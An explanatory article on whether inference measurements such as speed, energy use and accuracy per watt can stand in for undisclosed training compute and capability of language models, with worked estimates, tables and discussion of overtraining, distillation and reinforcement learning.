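# Performance per watt and other inference measures as proxies for AI capability and training compute

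## Training compute, capability and what is missing when developers do not report

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training an artificial intelligence model. It is a common measure of an AI project's scale, partly because performance improves fairly regularly as compute increases. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models over a wide range of sizes and found that the error in predicting text fell along a smooth curve as compute rose. By their fit, doubling the compute reduces the error by only about 3%, even when the developer splits the compute optimally between a larger model and more data.

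Capability, as distinct from training compute, is how well a model performs tasks, measured in practice by its scores on a stated set of tests under stated conditions. More compute has usually led to more capability, but data and methods matter too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports, for example, that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers stored inside a model).

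Developers of leading models now mostly do not disclose their training compute. Outsiders can still measure a model's speed, price and knowledge of obscure facts during inference, which is the running of a trained model to produce output. If they have physical access to the hardware, they can also measure its electricity use. An inference measurement could serve as a proxy for training compute or capability when these cannot be measured directly.

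Forecasters want to know training compute because many predictions of AI's future capabilities start from it, as the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI explained in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Regulators want to know it because some laws, such as the EU's AI Act, set requirements for models trained with more than a given amount of compute.

### Operations, tokens and parameters

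One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs each second. A machine running at 1e15 FLOP/s (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) for a day performs 8.64e19 FLOP. Some authors count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while Epoch AI counts them as two, which can double a figure. Epoch also ignores precision, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counts as much as one on 32-bit numbers.

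Language models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. A dense model uses all of them for every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many of its parameters in separate blocks and sends each token through only a few blocks, so only some of its parameters, called active parameters, process a given token. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for each token. It is also an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the weights and run them on their own hardware, whereas the developer of a closed model does not release the weights.

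Inference has two phases. During prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt in parallel, in one pass through the network. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and each token needs its own pass because it depends on the one before. A 1,000-token prompt with a 200-token answer therefore takes one pass for the prompt and then about 200 in sequence, by the accounting in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026).

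Each decoding pass has to fetch the active weights from memory, and if the pass produces only one token, most of the chip's arithmetic units sit idle while they wait. Operators therefore group users' requests, and the number a chip processes together is called the batch size. In a larger batch, more tokens share each fetch of the weights, which can greatly reduce the time and energy per token, though the arithmetic per token stays the same.

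### Two rules of thumb

Kaplan and colleagues also wrote down the arithmetic that most people in the field still use. Processing one token involves one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. With N parameters, that makes about 2N FLOP for a forward pass, the computation that turns the text so far into a prediction of the next token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. At every layer it computes one set of gradients for the weights and another for the layer's inputs, and each set costs about as much as the forward pass did. So the backward pass costs about 4N, a full training step costs 6N per token, and for D training tokens:

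Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Inference compute ≈ 2 × N per token

For a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the number of parameters active for each token. The idea goes back at least to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. It counted only half the parameters of T5, an older Google model, because only half are active for any one token.

The table applies both rules to three models. The figures for the two smaller ones come from *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data that used 6ND on a dozen models. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) gives the parameter and token counts for DeepSeek-V3 and puts its training compute at about 3e24 FLOP.

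| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (6ND) | Inference per token (2N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatologyAI 8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 4.8e22 FLOP | 1.6e10 FLOP |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7e24 FLOP | 1.6e10 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3e24 FLOP | 7.4e10 FLOP |

The two 8-billion-parameter models need the same amount of arithmetic per token to run, but one took 36 times as much compute to train. Putting DeepSeek-V3's total parameters into the formula gives 6e25 FLOP, which is about 18 times too high.

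Both rules leave things out. The main omission in the arithmetic is attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. Kaplan and colleagues dropped it because their texts were only 1,024 tokens long. Under their formula, a model of standard shape with a width of 8,192 (the number of values it carries for each token between layers) uses about 1% more compute for attention at that length. At roughly 98,000 tokens, attention takes as much compute as everything else combined. *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a model for writing code, includes the same term in its derivation and triples it for training to account for the backward pass. So 2N is a decent estimate for short exchanges but too low for long documents.

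Compute figures can also differ in which stages of training they count. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pretraining) and then refine it, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training reinforces the good ones. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, describes its 6ND figure as an estimate, not a measured total. The figure excludes reinforcement learning, and the report warns that the stages counted for the rival models in its comparison vary.

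Training compute also does not normally include the experiments that precede the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs of released models accounted for about 10% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. These are shares of spending, not of FLOP. From here on, training compute means the operations that went into the released model, including pretraining and later stages but excluding failed experiments.

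### How Epoch AI estimates an unreported figure

When a developer doesn't publish its training compute, Epoch AI has two main ways to estimate it. It prefers to count operations, multiplying the FLOP in one forward pass by three to include the backward pass, then by the number of training examples and the number of times the training went through them. For an ordinary language model this comes to 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed in training.

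The alternative starts from the hardware:

Training compute ≈ chips × time × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet and depends on the number format, since chips handle 16-bit numbers much faster than 32-bit ones. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that the training run achieved. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so Epoch AI treats 30–50% as typical of large runs. Its paper *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* lists 25% for GPT-3 and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Denain and Wu assumed 15–35% for pretraining on the H800, which has the same peak speed as Nvidia's H100 but slower memory and connections.

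Epoch's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI wrote that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. The company did not give the number format. Epoch assumed 16-bit, at which a V100 peaks at 125e12 FLOP/s, and a utilisation of 0.3. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

2,500 × 86,400 × 125e12 × 0.3 = 8.1e21 FLOP

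If the run had reached 50% utilisation, the estimate would be 1.35e22, which is not a large change by the standards of this field. A wrong guess about how the chip was used can cause a larger error. For MedBERT, a medical language model, the developers reported the chip and the training time, but not the precision or whether they used the V100's specialised matrix units. Epoch estimates that these omissions alone could change the result by a factor of four.

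The two methods agree well when a model's training is well documented. For Meta's Llama 2-70B, Epoch AI estimates 7.7e23 FLOP from 1.72 million chip-hours at an assumed 40% utilisation, and 8.4e23 FLOP from 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens. The two estimates would match at a utilisation of 43.5%.

Epoch grades its records by how far off they might be, and treats each grade's range as a 90% confidence interval. A "Confident" record should be right to within a factor of 3 in either direction, a "Likely" one to within 10, and a "Speculative" one to within 31. A speculative estimate of 1e25 FLOP could therefore mean anything from about 3e23 to 3e26, a thousandfold range. Epoch grades GPT-4 as speculative because it had to work from second-hand reports of the model's hardware and training time. When even such reports are unavailable, Epoch may infer compute from a model's test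 scores.

### What developers of recent models disclose

For recent closed models, nearly every input to these formulas is missing. Counting operations requires the number of active parameters and training tokens. The hardware method requires the type and number of chips, the training duration, the number format and the utilisation. Utilisation figures are rare for all kinds of models. Epoch AI's database has them for 63 of its 3,731 models, while it has training compute figures for 1,429.

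GPT-4.5 shows how training compute is estimated when the developer does not report it. To estimate what OpenAI spent on the model, Epoch AI put the training cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, and the run at 90 to 165 days. Multiplying the two low figures and the two high figures gives a range of 3.6 million to 16.5 million chip-days, which does not include the uncertainty about utilisation. For GPT-4o, Epoch estimated training compute at 1e25 to 5e25 FLOP.

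Developers have reported almost no training compute figures for the leading American models of 2025 and 2026. The 2026 AI Index covers 95 notable models from 2025, 50 of them American, and notes that US models in recent years "have not directly reported their training compute". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also withhold parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audits 62 selected systems up to August 2026. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 lacked even an outside estimate, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Costa chose the systems for a particular analysis, so the sample is not a census.

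Developers have also been disclosing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they reveal, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. Training compute was among the most opaque topics. AI21 Labs, one of the better scorers, reported a figure of 6e23 FLOP in 2024 but gave none in 2025. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored no points on the index's indicators for basic model information, which include size (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

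Developers of open-weight models often don't report compute either. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 releases with downloadable weights and found only two that met their full criterion for reporting the compute of the final run. But 37 of the 41 gave the size of the training data, and anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters, which is enough to estimate compute with 6ND. That is probably why all 35 open-weight systems in Costa's sample have a compute estimate. Researchers who want to include closed models have to rely on other people's estimates. For *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, a 2026 study of what drives model performance, the only parameter and token counts the researchers could find for large proprietary models were one website's estimates.

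### Three tests for a proxy

An inference measure could be useful here without being exact, and the precision needed depends on the use. Three tests distinguish the possibilities.

A proxy passes the ranking test if a model with a higher reading took more compute to train, or is more capable, than a model with a lower one. Ranking models is easier when they differ widely. The models in the *ÜberWeb* table differ by a factor of almost 100 in training compute, so even a crude measure might sort most of them. The leading models of a single year, which are the ones people argue about, are much closer together and therefore harder to rank.

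The size test measures how close a proxy's estimate is to the actual training compute. A proxy could rank every model correctly and still put each of them ten times too low. By Epoch's grades, a proxy accurate to within a factor of 3 would be as good as a well-documented record, while one that can be off by a factor of 31 adds little to what Epoch already has for GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a fivefold error misplaces a model by about a year of progress.

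The transfer test is whether the relation holds over time and across developers. A rule fitted to one company's models in 2024 may fail for another company's in 2026 because chips, software, model designs and prices have changed. This test is the hardest of the three to apply here, because researchers can check a proxy for training compute only on models whose training compute they know. Those are mostly open-weight models, but researchers want to use the proxy on closed ones.

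Capability data have a similar gap. In Costa's sample, only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, as measured by the evaluator METR. All seven were closed, and none of the 35 open-weight systems had a time horizon. Costa also cautions against treating the missing compute figures as missing at random, because whether a figure exists depends on the developer, the type of access and the year.

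## The argument from running cost to training compute, step by step

The number of active parameters, N, appears in both rules of thumb: a model needs about 2N FLOP per token to run and 6ND to train, where D is the number of training tokens. A model with more active parameters is therefore slower and uses more energy per token, and it also takes more compute to train on a given amount of text. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, used the running half of this relation to estimate from speed and price that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters. Going from a measurement of this kind to training compute, and then to capability, takes three steps:

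1. A model's speed or energy use on known hardware reveals its active parameters.
2. Its active parameters reveal its training compute.
3. Its training compute reveals its capability.

The errors from each step multiply. If the estimate of active parameters is off by a factor of 2 and the step to training compute introduces a further error of a factor of 5, the result can be off by a factor of 10.

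### From running cost to active parameters

This reasoning is sound if everything else is equal. Twice the active parameters means about twice the arithmetic per token and twice as many weights to fetch from memory. But the chip, number format, batch size and text length also affect speed and energy, so an outsider has to know them or hold them fixed.

*Green AI* (2026) modelled the energy that language models use to complete code. On one of its two benchmarks, a regression on active parameters, input and output tokens, programming language and bit width (the number of bits per stored weight) explained 96% of the variation in energy use. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested 86 open-weight models and found a much weaker relation. The rank correlation between energy and active parameters was only 0.28 to 0.52, where 1 would mean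 that both put the models in the same order. The rank correlation between energy and the number of tokens generated was 0.70 to 0.79.

The two results are compatible. Yang and Armour measured energy per attempt at a question, and some models write far longer answers than others, especially when they reason at length first. The *Green AI* regression included token counts and bit width as inputs. So someone who also knows those quantities can probably estimate a model's size fairly well from its energy use. For a closed model, an outsider usually doesn't know the bit width or the batch size.

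### From active parameters to training compute

Even if the first step gave N exactly, training compute would still depend on D, and inference measurements provide no information about D. Training changes the values of the weights but not how many there are, so a finished model does the same number of multiplications per token whether its developer trained it for a week or a year.

The step would work if every developer chose D from N by the same rule, and there is a well-known candidate. The Chinchilla rule, which takes its name from a DeepMind model of 2022, is an answer to the question of how to split a fixed amount of training compute between a larger model and more text. The split that gives the lowest prediction error is roughly 20 tokens per parameter. With D = 20N, the formula needs only N:

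Training compute ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

An 8-billion-parameter model that follows the rule trains on 160 billion tokens and takes 7.7e21 FLOP. Now suppose that another developer trains a model of the same size on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 8e9 × 1.5e13 = 7.2e23 FLOP

That is about 94 times as much compute. Yet both models use 1.6e10 FLOP per token when they run, and they have the same speed and energy use on the same chip with the same settings.

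Models trained with the same compute can also differ in how much arithmetic they need per token. With 7.2e23 FLOP, a developer could follow the Chinchilla rule and train a model of about 77 billion parameters on 1.5 trillion tokens. That model would need nearly ten times as much arithmetic per token as the 8-billion-parameter model, which used the same training compute.

### Why developers overtrain

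Training a model on more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends is called overtraining. It usually makes economic sense, because the rule minimises prediction error for a given amount of training compute and ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Of the two models trained with 7.2e23 FLOP, the larger would need about 7.7e23 FLOP to serve 5 trillion tokens to users, more than its whole training run, and the smaller would need about 8e22. The larger model should be somewhat better, but a developer with many users may accept a slightly worse model that takes a tenth of the compute to run.

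Erdil dates the change to the surge in demand that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4. Until March 2023, in this account, developers mostly tried to reach a given capability with as little training compute as possible. Once inference became a large part of their costs, they had a reason to train smaller models for longer. Reasoning models strengthened this incentive because they may generate many tokens that the user never sees.

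The recommended ratio had changed shortly before. Under the older scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, the optimal model was much larger and trained on less data, so even a developer following the recommendations would have chosen a different D for the same N in 2021 than in 2023.

Erdil illustrates overtraining with Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, two Meta models of the same size. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, and the commonly quoted figure for Llama 3 is about 15 trillion. Llama 3 therefore used about 7.5 times as much training compute, although both models do the same amount of arithmetic per token. A proxy based on model size would give the same estimate of training compute for both.

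DeepSeek's V4 models, the successors of V3, give a similar comparison for mixture-of-experts designs. DeepSeek lists 13 billion active parameters for V4-Flash and 49 billion for V4-Pro, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives their token counts. The compute figures below come from applying 6ND to these numbers.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Training compute (6ND) |
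|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 | 8.4e23 FLOP |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 214 | 6.3e24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 3.3e24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2,460 | 2.5e24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 | 9.7e24 FLOP |

V4-Pro has 1.3 times as many active parameters as V3 but took about three times the training compute. V3 has 2.8 times as many active parameters as V4-Flash but took 1.3 times the training compute. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 tie for the most active parameters in the table, yet Llama 2 70B took the least training compute of any model in it.

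Even when N is known exactly, training compute can only be placed within a rough range if we assume that developers no longer go below 20 tokens per parameter and that none goes above the 36 trillion tokens of Qwen3-8B. An 8-billion-parameter model would then have taken between 7.7e21 and 1.7e24 FLOP, a factor of 15 either side of the middle. On Epoch AI's scale, that uncertainty lies between a "Likely" record and a "Speculative" one. For a dense 70-billion-parameter model, the range is 5.9e23 to 1.5e25 FLOP, or a factor of 5 either side. The uncertainty shrinks for larger models because 20 tokens per parameter already uses up much of the available text. It would widen again if developers found a way to train on far more tokens, for instance by generating them.

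### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to match a larger one, most simply by training it on text generated by the larger one. When applied to the smaller model, the formula 6ND leaves out the compute used to train the larger one. Erdil thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models, in which case the compute behind these two models' abilities would be much greater than their size implies.

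Sometimes the developer never releases the teacher models. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek started from one pretrained model and used large-scale reinforcement learning to train separate specialists for six areas, including mathematics, programming and web search. The specialists then generated training data for the final model, but its running cost doesn't reflect the compute used to train them.

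Synthetic data, or training text generated by a model, raises the same problem on a larger scale. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes pipelines that produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining. If a model with 30 billion active parameters had generated them all, generation alone would have taken 2 × 3e10 × 1e13 = 6e23 FLOP, about two-thirds of the pretraining compute of the 7B model in the same family. That generator size is hypothetical. Several models also shared the data, so each model's share of this compute would be smaller.

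*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports measurements for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models. Generating synthetic data took about 4.9 million GPU-hours on older AMD chips, and the final training runs took 1.5 million on Nvidia H100s. Hours on such different chips are hard to compare. The estimated carbon emissions are easier to compare, at 675 tonnes for the data and 647 tonnes for all the final runs together. For Olmo 3, generating the training data used about as much energy as the training itself.

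Whether teacher models and data generators count toward a model's training compute is partly a matter of definition. Epoch AI's formula leaves them out, so its figure is too low if training compute is taken to mean the effort it took to build the model.

### Reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, a model with N active parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token to generate an answer and another 6N to train on it, for a total of about 8N per token if the developer uses every answer once. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that 2 trillion tokens were generated to train DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so this rule gives 5.9e23 FLOP, in line with Epoch's figure of about 6e23.

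The survey *LLMs4All* (2025) notes that R1 activates the same number of parameters per token as V3. Generating a token therefore takes the same amount of arithmetic in both models. R1 took about a fifth more compute to train and is much better at reasoning, but measuring its energy per token would show neither difference.

The amount of compute developers put into this stage varies enormously. Epoch has published estimates, and Morrison and colleagues give figures for Olmo 3. Other figures appear in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-V3.2*, in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), which describes a model for Indian languages, and in Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, about a coding model.

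| Model | What the share measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Reinforcement learning against pretraining, FLOP | under 0.01% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | All post-training against total, GPU-hours | 0.2% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Reinforcement learning against the base model's pretraining | under 1% |
| Indic-first model | Reinforcement learning against recorded total, GPU-hours | 1.4% |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | Final post-training stages against base model, GPU-hours | 9% |
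| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Post-training budget against pretraining cost | over 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning against pretraining, FLOP | about 20% |
| Composer 1.5 | Post-training against base model's pretraining | over 100% |

These shares are not strictly comparable. GPU-hours in particular overstate the arithmetic, because chips spend much of this stage waiting. In the Olmo 3 runs, the chips that updated the weights sat idle about 75% of the time while others generated answers. The shares for Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron Ultra are very low because both models first trained on worked solutions from stronger reasoning models, so they got some of their ability through distillation.

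Composer 1.5 is the hardest case for the proxy. Cursor built it from the same pretrained model as Composer 1 but scaled reinforcement learning 20-fold. If the architecture did not change, the arithmetic per token stayed the same while total training compute rose to more than twice what the base model took. Cursor later did something similar with Composer 2 and 2.5. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, both are built on the open-weight Kimi K2.5, but Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks.

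A fixed correction, such as adding 20% to every estimate, would not solve this. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on chess to find the best split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. That result is for solving a puzzle on the first try. When the model had 16 tries, more pretraining was often the better use of compute. These chess models are very different from commercial systems, but if the pattern holds there, the hidden share is largest for the models with the largest compute budgets, which are the ones people most want to know about.

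Running cost can fall as training compute rises. DeepSeek-V3.2 started from an existing model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, and trained on more than 900 billion additional tokens before post-training. This training was partly meant to adapt the model to a form of attention that needs less compute, in which each token attends to a limited selection of earlier tokens instead of all of them. The resulting model took more compute to train than its predecessor but costs less to run on long texts.

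So far, though, reinforcement learning is a smaller source of error than the token count. Even the Composer figure implies an error of somewhat more than a factor of 2, compared with a factor of 94 from the token count in the worked example. This could change if developers keep scaling up reinforcement learning.

### Research compute and models that catch up

This argument concerns only the compute behind a released model, which accounts for a minority of a developer's spending on research compute. Denain and Wu found this at all three companies they studied, even though OpenAI's $5 billion budget was more than 20 times that of either of the others. They caution that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of actual operations than of spending.

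The Olmo 3 records show a similar pattern in GPU-hours. Development, including failed runs and tests of different data mixtures, took 82% of the total, excluding data generation. Development's share was 68.5% for pretraining and above 90% for each later stage, where the final runs were short but the team tried many variants.

A company that follows others can skip some of these experiments, because it already knows what worked. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the frontier to put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this expectation and Z.ai does not, but three companies are too few to settle the question.

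Some people who follow AI forecasting also conclude that running cost is a more meaningful measure than training compute for a small model that catches up with a larger one. Training compute matters for the largest models because it can limit them. A small catch-up model depends largely on earlier research and on the larger models its developer learned from or distilled. Outsiders can't add up the compute behind that work, but they can see the running cost, which determines how many copies of the model a given number of chips can run.

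This seems right for questions about how widely and cheaply a capability will spread, and it is a reason to care about running cost for its own sake. But it does not justify inferring training compute from running cost, and it leaves open how much compute a newcomer without access to earlier models would need to build a model with the same capability.

### Ranking models within one generation

The best defense of the proxy is that it doesn't have to work across all models. Within one generation from one developer, models tend to share data, methods and chips, and the developer may train them on similar numbers of tokens or at similar ratios of tokens to parameters. Either similarity is enough to rank the models by training compute, because compute rises with the parameter count N in both cases. It is proportional to N if the number of tokens is the same for every model, and to N² if the ratio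 is the same.

The K2-Horizon family is a good test because its developer published everything needed. The table counts active parameters, excluding the layers that convert tokens to and from numbers, and covers only pretraining.

| Model | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Pretraining compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 0.88 billion | 5.0 trillion | 5,700 | 2.7e22 FLOP |
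| 3.7B | 3.8 billion | 21.9 trillion | 5,800 | 5.0e23 FLOP |
| 36B-A4B | 4.7 billion | 21.9 trillion | 4,700 | 6.1e23 FLOP |
| 7B | 6.9 billion | 21.9 trillion | 3,200 | 9.1e23 FLOP |
| 375B-A23B | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 640 | 2.1e24 FLOP |
| 32B | 32.2 billion | 21.9 trillion | 680 | 4.2e24 FLOP |

Ordering the six models by active parameters gives the same list as ordering them by training compute. The ratio of tokens to parameters varies ninefold, but the two orderings match partly because four of the six models trained on the same number of tokens. Compute also rises with active parameters in DeepSeek's V4 pair, where the larger model has 3.8 times the active parameters of the smaller one and used 3.9 times the compute.

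Estimating the amount of compute is harder. Suppose an outsider knew the training compute of the dense 32B model and scaled it down in proportion to active parameters. The estimate for the 375B-A23B would be 45% too high, which is good by the standards of this field. For the 0.9B it would be more than four times too high, because the developer trained its smallest model on far fewer tokens.

The reply also depends on knowing which models were trained in similar ways. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens with 32 billion active parameters, almost the same number as the dense K2-Horizon 32B. Its training compute comes to 3.0e24 FLOP, and K2-Horizon 32B took about 40% more. For closed models, an outsider may not know whether two releases share a training recipe, or whether the cheaper one is distilled from the other. The proxy is therefore most useful for ranking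 models that differ several-fold in size and come from a developer that trains its models consistently.

### From training compute to capability

The K2-Horizon models also show why a correct compute figure may not be enough to judge capability. The 36B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, trained on the same data as the dense 32B but took about a seventh of the compute because it has a seventh of the active parameters. Yet it matches the 32B or comes within a few points of it on every benchmark in *K2-Horizon*. The family's flagship, the 375B-A23B, took only half as much pretraining compute as the 32B.

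This last step assumes that a given amount of compute produces about the same capability regardless of the design, the data and the year, but the compute that developers need for a given test score has been falling. Size alone is also a weak guide to capability, at least among small models. *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) found that parameter count correlated strongly with time and energy per token but only weakly with the precision of the answers.

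Capability also depends on how someone runs the model, which training compute does not measure. Yang and Armour compared 44 pairs of configurations, each with the same weights and hardware but with reasoning mode on in one and off in the other. Turning it on raised energy use about 3.7-fold on average, while the gain in test scores varied widely across model families.

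## Performance per watt and accuracy per watt

A researcher who can run a model can test its capability directly instead of making an uncertain inference from training compute. Accuracy per watt combines the test result with the electricity the chip uses. Despite the similar name, it differs from performance per watt, a much older measure of how efficiently a chip does arithmetic.

Power and energy are also easy to mix up. A watt is one joule per second, so a chip that draws 300 W for 10 seconds uses 3,000 J.

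### Four quantities

| Quantity | Formula | Unit | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s per watt | Peak FLOP/s ÷ power draw | FLOP per joule | The chip, for one number format |
| Tokens per joule | Tokens generated ÷ energy used | Tokens per joule | The model and chip together, for one workload |
| Accuracy per watt | Average accuracy ÷ average power draw | 1/W | The model and chip together, for one set of questions |
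| Accuracy per joule | Average accuracy ÷ average energy per query | 1/J | The model and chip together, for one set of questions |

Engineers usually use "performance per watt" to mean a chip's FLOP/s per watt. Nvidia's H100 reaches up to 1.4e12 FLOP/s per watt on 16-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Because a watt is a joule per second, that is also 1.4e12 FLOP per joule. The calculation doesn't involve a language model, but the result limits how many tokens per joule a model can generate on the chip. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 1.6e10 FLOP per token, so it could generate at most 88 tokens per joule on an H100. Real figures are much lower when the chip spends most of its time fetching weights from memory.

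Tokens per joule depends heavily on what users ask for. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), a dataset of power readings from GPUs running language models, reports 0.26 to 0.37 J per output token for most combinations of prompt and answer length, or 2.7 to 3.8 tokens per joule. With 2,048-token prompts and 128-token answers, the energy rises to 0.89 J per output token, or 1.1 tokens per joule, because the energy for reading the prompt is divided among few output tokens. In *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (2026), Gemma-3-12B used 943 J for one 256-token answer on a small Nvidia Jetson board, or about 0.27 tokens per joule. Yang and Armour therefore reject a fixed energy per token for each model. The measure also ignores quality, since it counts tokens in wrong answers the same as tokens in correct ones.

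Accuracy per watt and accuracy per joule both include quality, but only accuracy per joule depends on how long a model takes to answer. Suppose two models answer 70% of questions correctly on a chip drawing 200 W, and one takes 10 seconds per question while the other takes 100. Both have an accuracy per watt of 0.0035. The faster model's accuracy per joule is ten times higher, because it uses 2,000 J per question and the slower one uses 20,000 J.

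Accuracy per joule is closer to performance per watt than accuracy per watt is. FLOP/s per watt divides one rate by another, so the seconds cancel. Accuracy is a share of questions rather than a rate, so dividing it by watts ignores how long the answers take. The true equivalent is correct answers per second per watt, which is the same as accuracy per joule for a chip handling one query at a time. The inverse of accuracy per joule is also easy to interpret, as the number of joules spent per correct answer. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) instead inverts the per-watt ratio and derives theoretical lower limits on that inverse for an algorithm and its hardware together.

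### The Intelligence per Watt study

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025) examines whether people's own devices could take over some of the queries that data centres now handle. It draws an analogy with personal computers. The energy efficiency of computing doubled about every year and a half from 1946 to 2009, and PCs took over much of the work of mainframes without ever matching their raw performance. A PC only had to do what its user needed within the power available on a desk. Similarly, a local model, which runs on the user's own device, only has to answer the user's questions acceptably within the device's power limit.

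The team tested more than 20 models with up to 20 billion active parameters on eight types of chip from personal machines and data centres. They used about a million queries, each a single question with no follow-up. Half a million were real ChatGPT prompts from WildChat, half a million were reasoning questions from NaturalReasoning, and 38,500 came from MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two harder tests of knowledge and reasoning.

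In the main comparisons, each chip handled one query at a time. This is realistic for a laptop with one user but not for a data centre, where batching uses much less energy per answer. The team sampled the power draw every 50 milliseconds and averaged it over ten runs of each query. They counted only the power drawn by the AI chip or, for Apple chips, by the GPU part.

Accuracy has two meanings in this study. For questions with a known answer, it is the share that the model answers correctly. Chat prompts, which make up about half of the queries, mostly have no single right answer, so a judge model compared each reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a larger open-weight model. A reply counted as correct if the judge considered it at least as good as Qwen3-235B's. In a summary for their lab's website, Saad-Falcon and colleagues call accuracy an "imperfect proxy" for capability.

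The best local model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered about 71% of the queries correctly. At least one local model answered correctly on 88.7% of them, but reaching that figure would require knowing in advance which model to use for each query.

To measure progress, the team took a leading local model and a leading local chip from each year. The last column of the table is accuracy divided by accuracy per watt and does not come from the study.

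| Year | Model | Chip | Accuracy | Accuracy per watt | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 7.92e-4 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 1.80e-3 | 271 W |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 4.18e-3 | 171 W |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better hardware. Accuracy per joule rose 18-fold, which they split into factors of 3.1 from models and 5.9 from hardware.

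The two totals cover different periods. The 18-fold gain took 16 months, from April 2024 to August 2025, which is equivalent to almost ninefold a year, while the per-watt gain works out at 2.3-fold a year. The chips also differ. The study's appendix charts accuracy per joule over those 16 months on Nvidia's A100, H100, H200 and L40S, most of which are data-centre chips.

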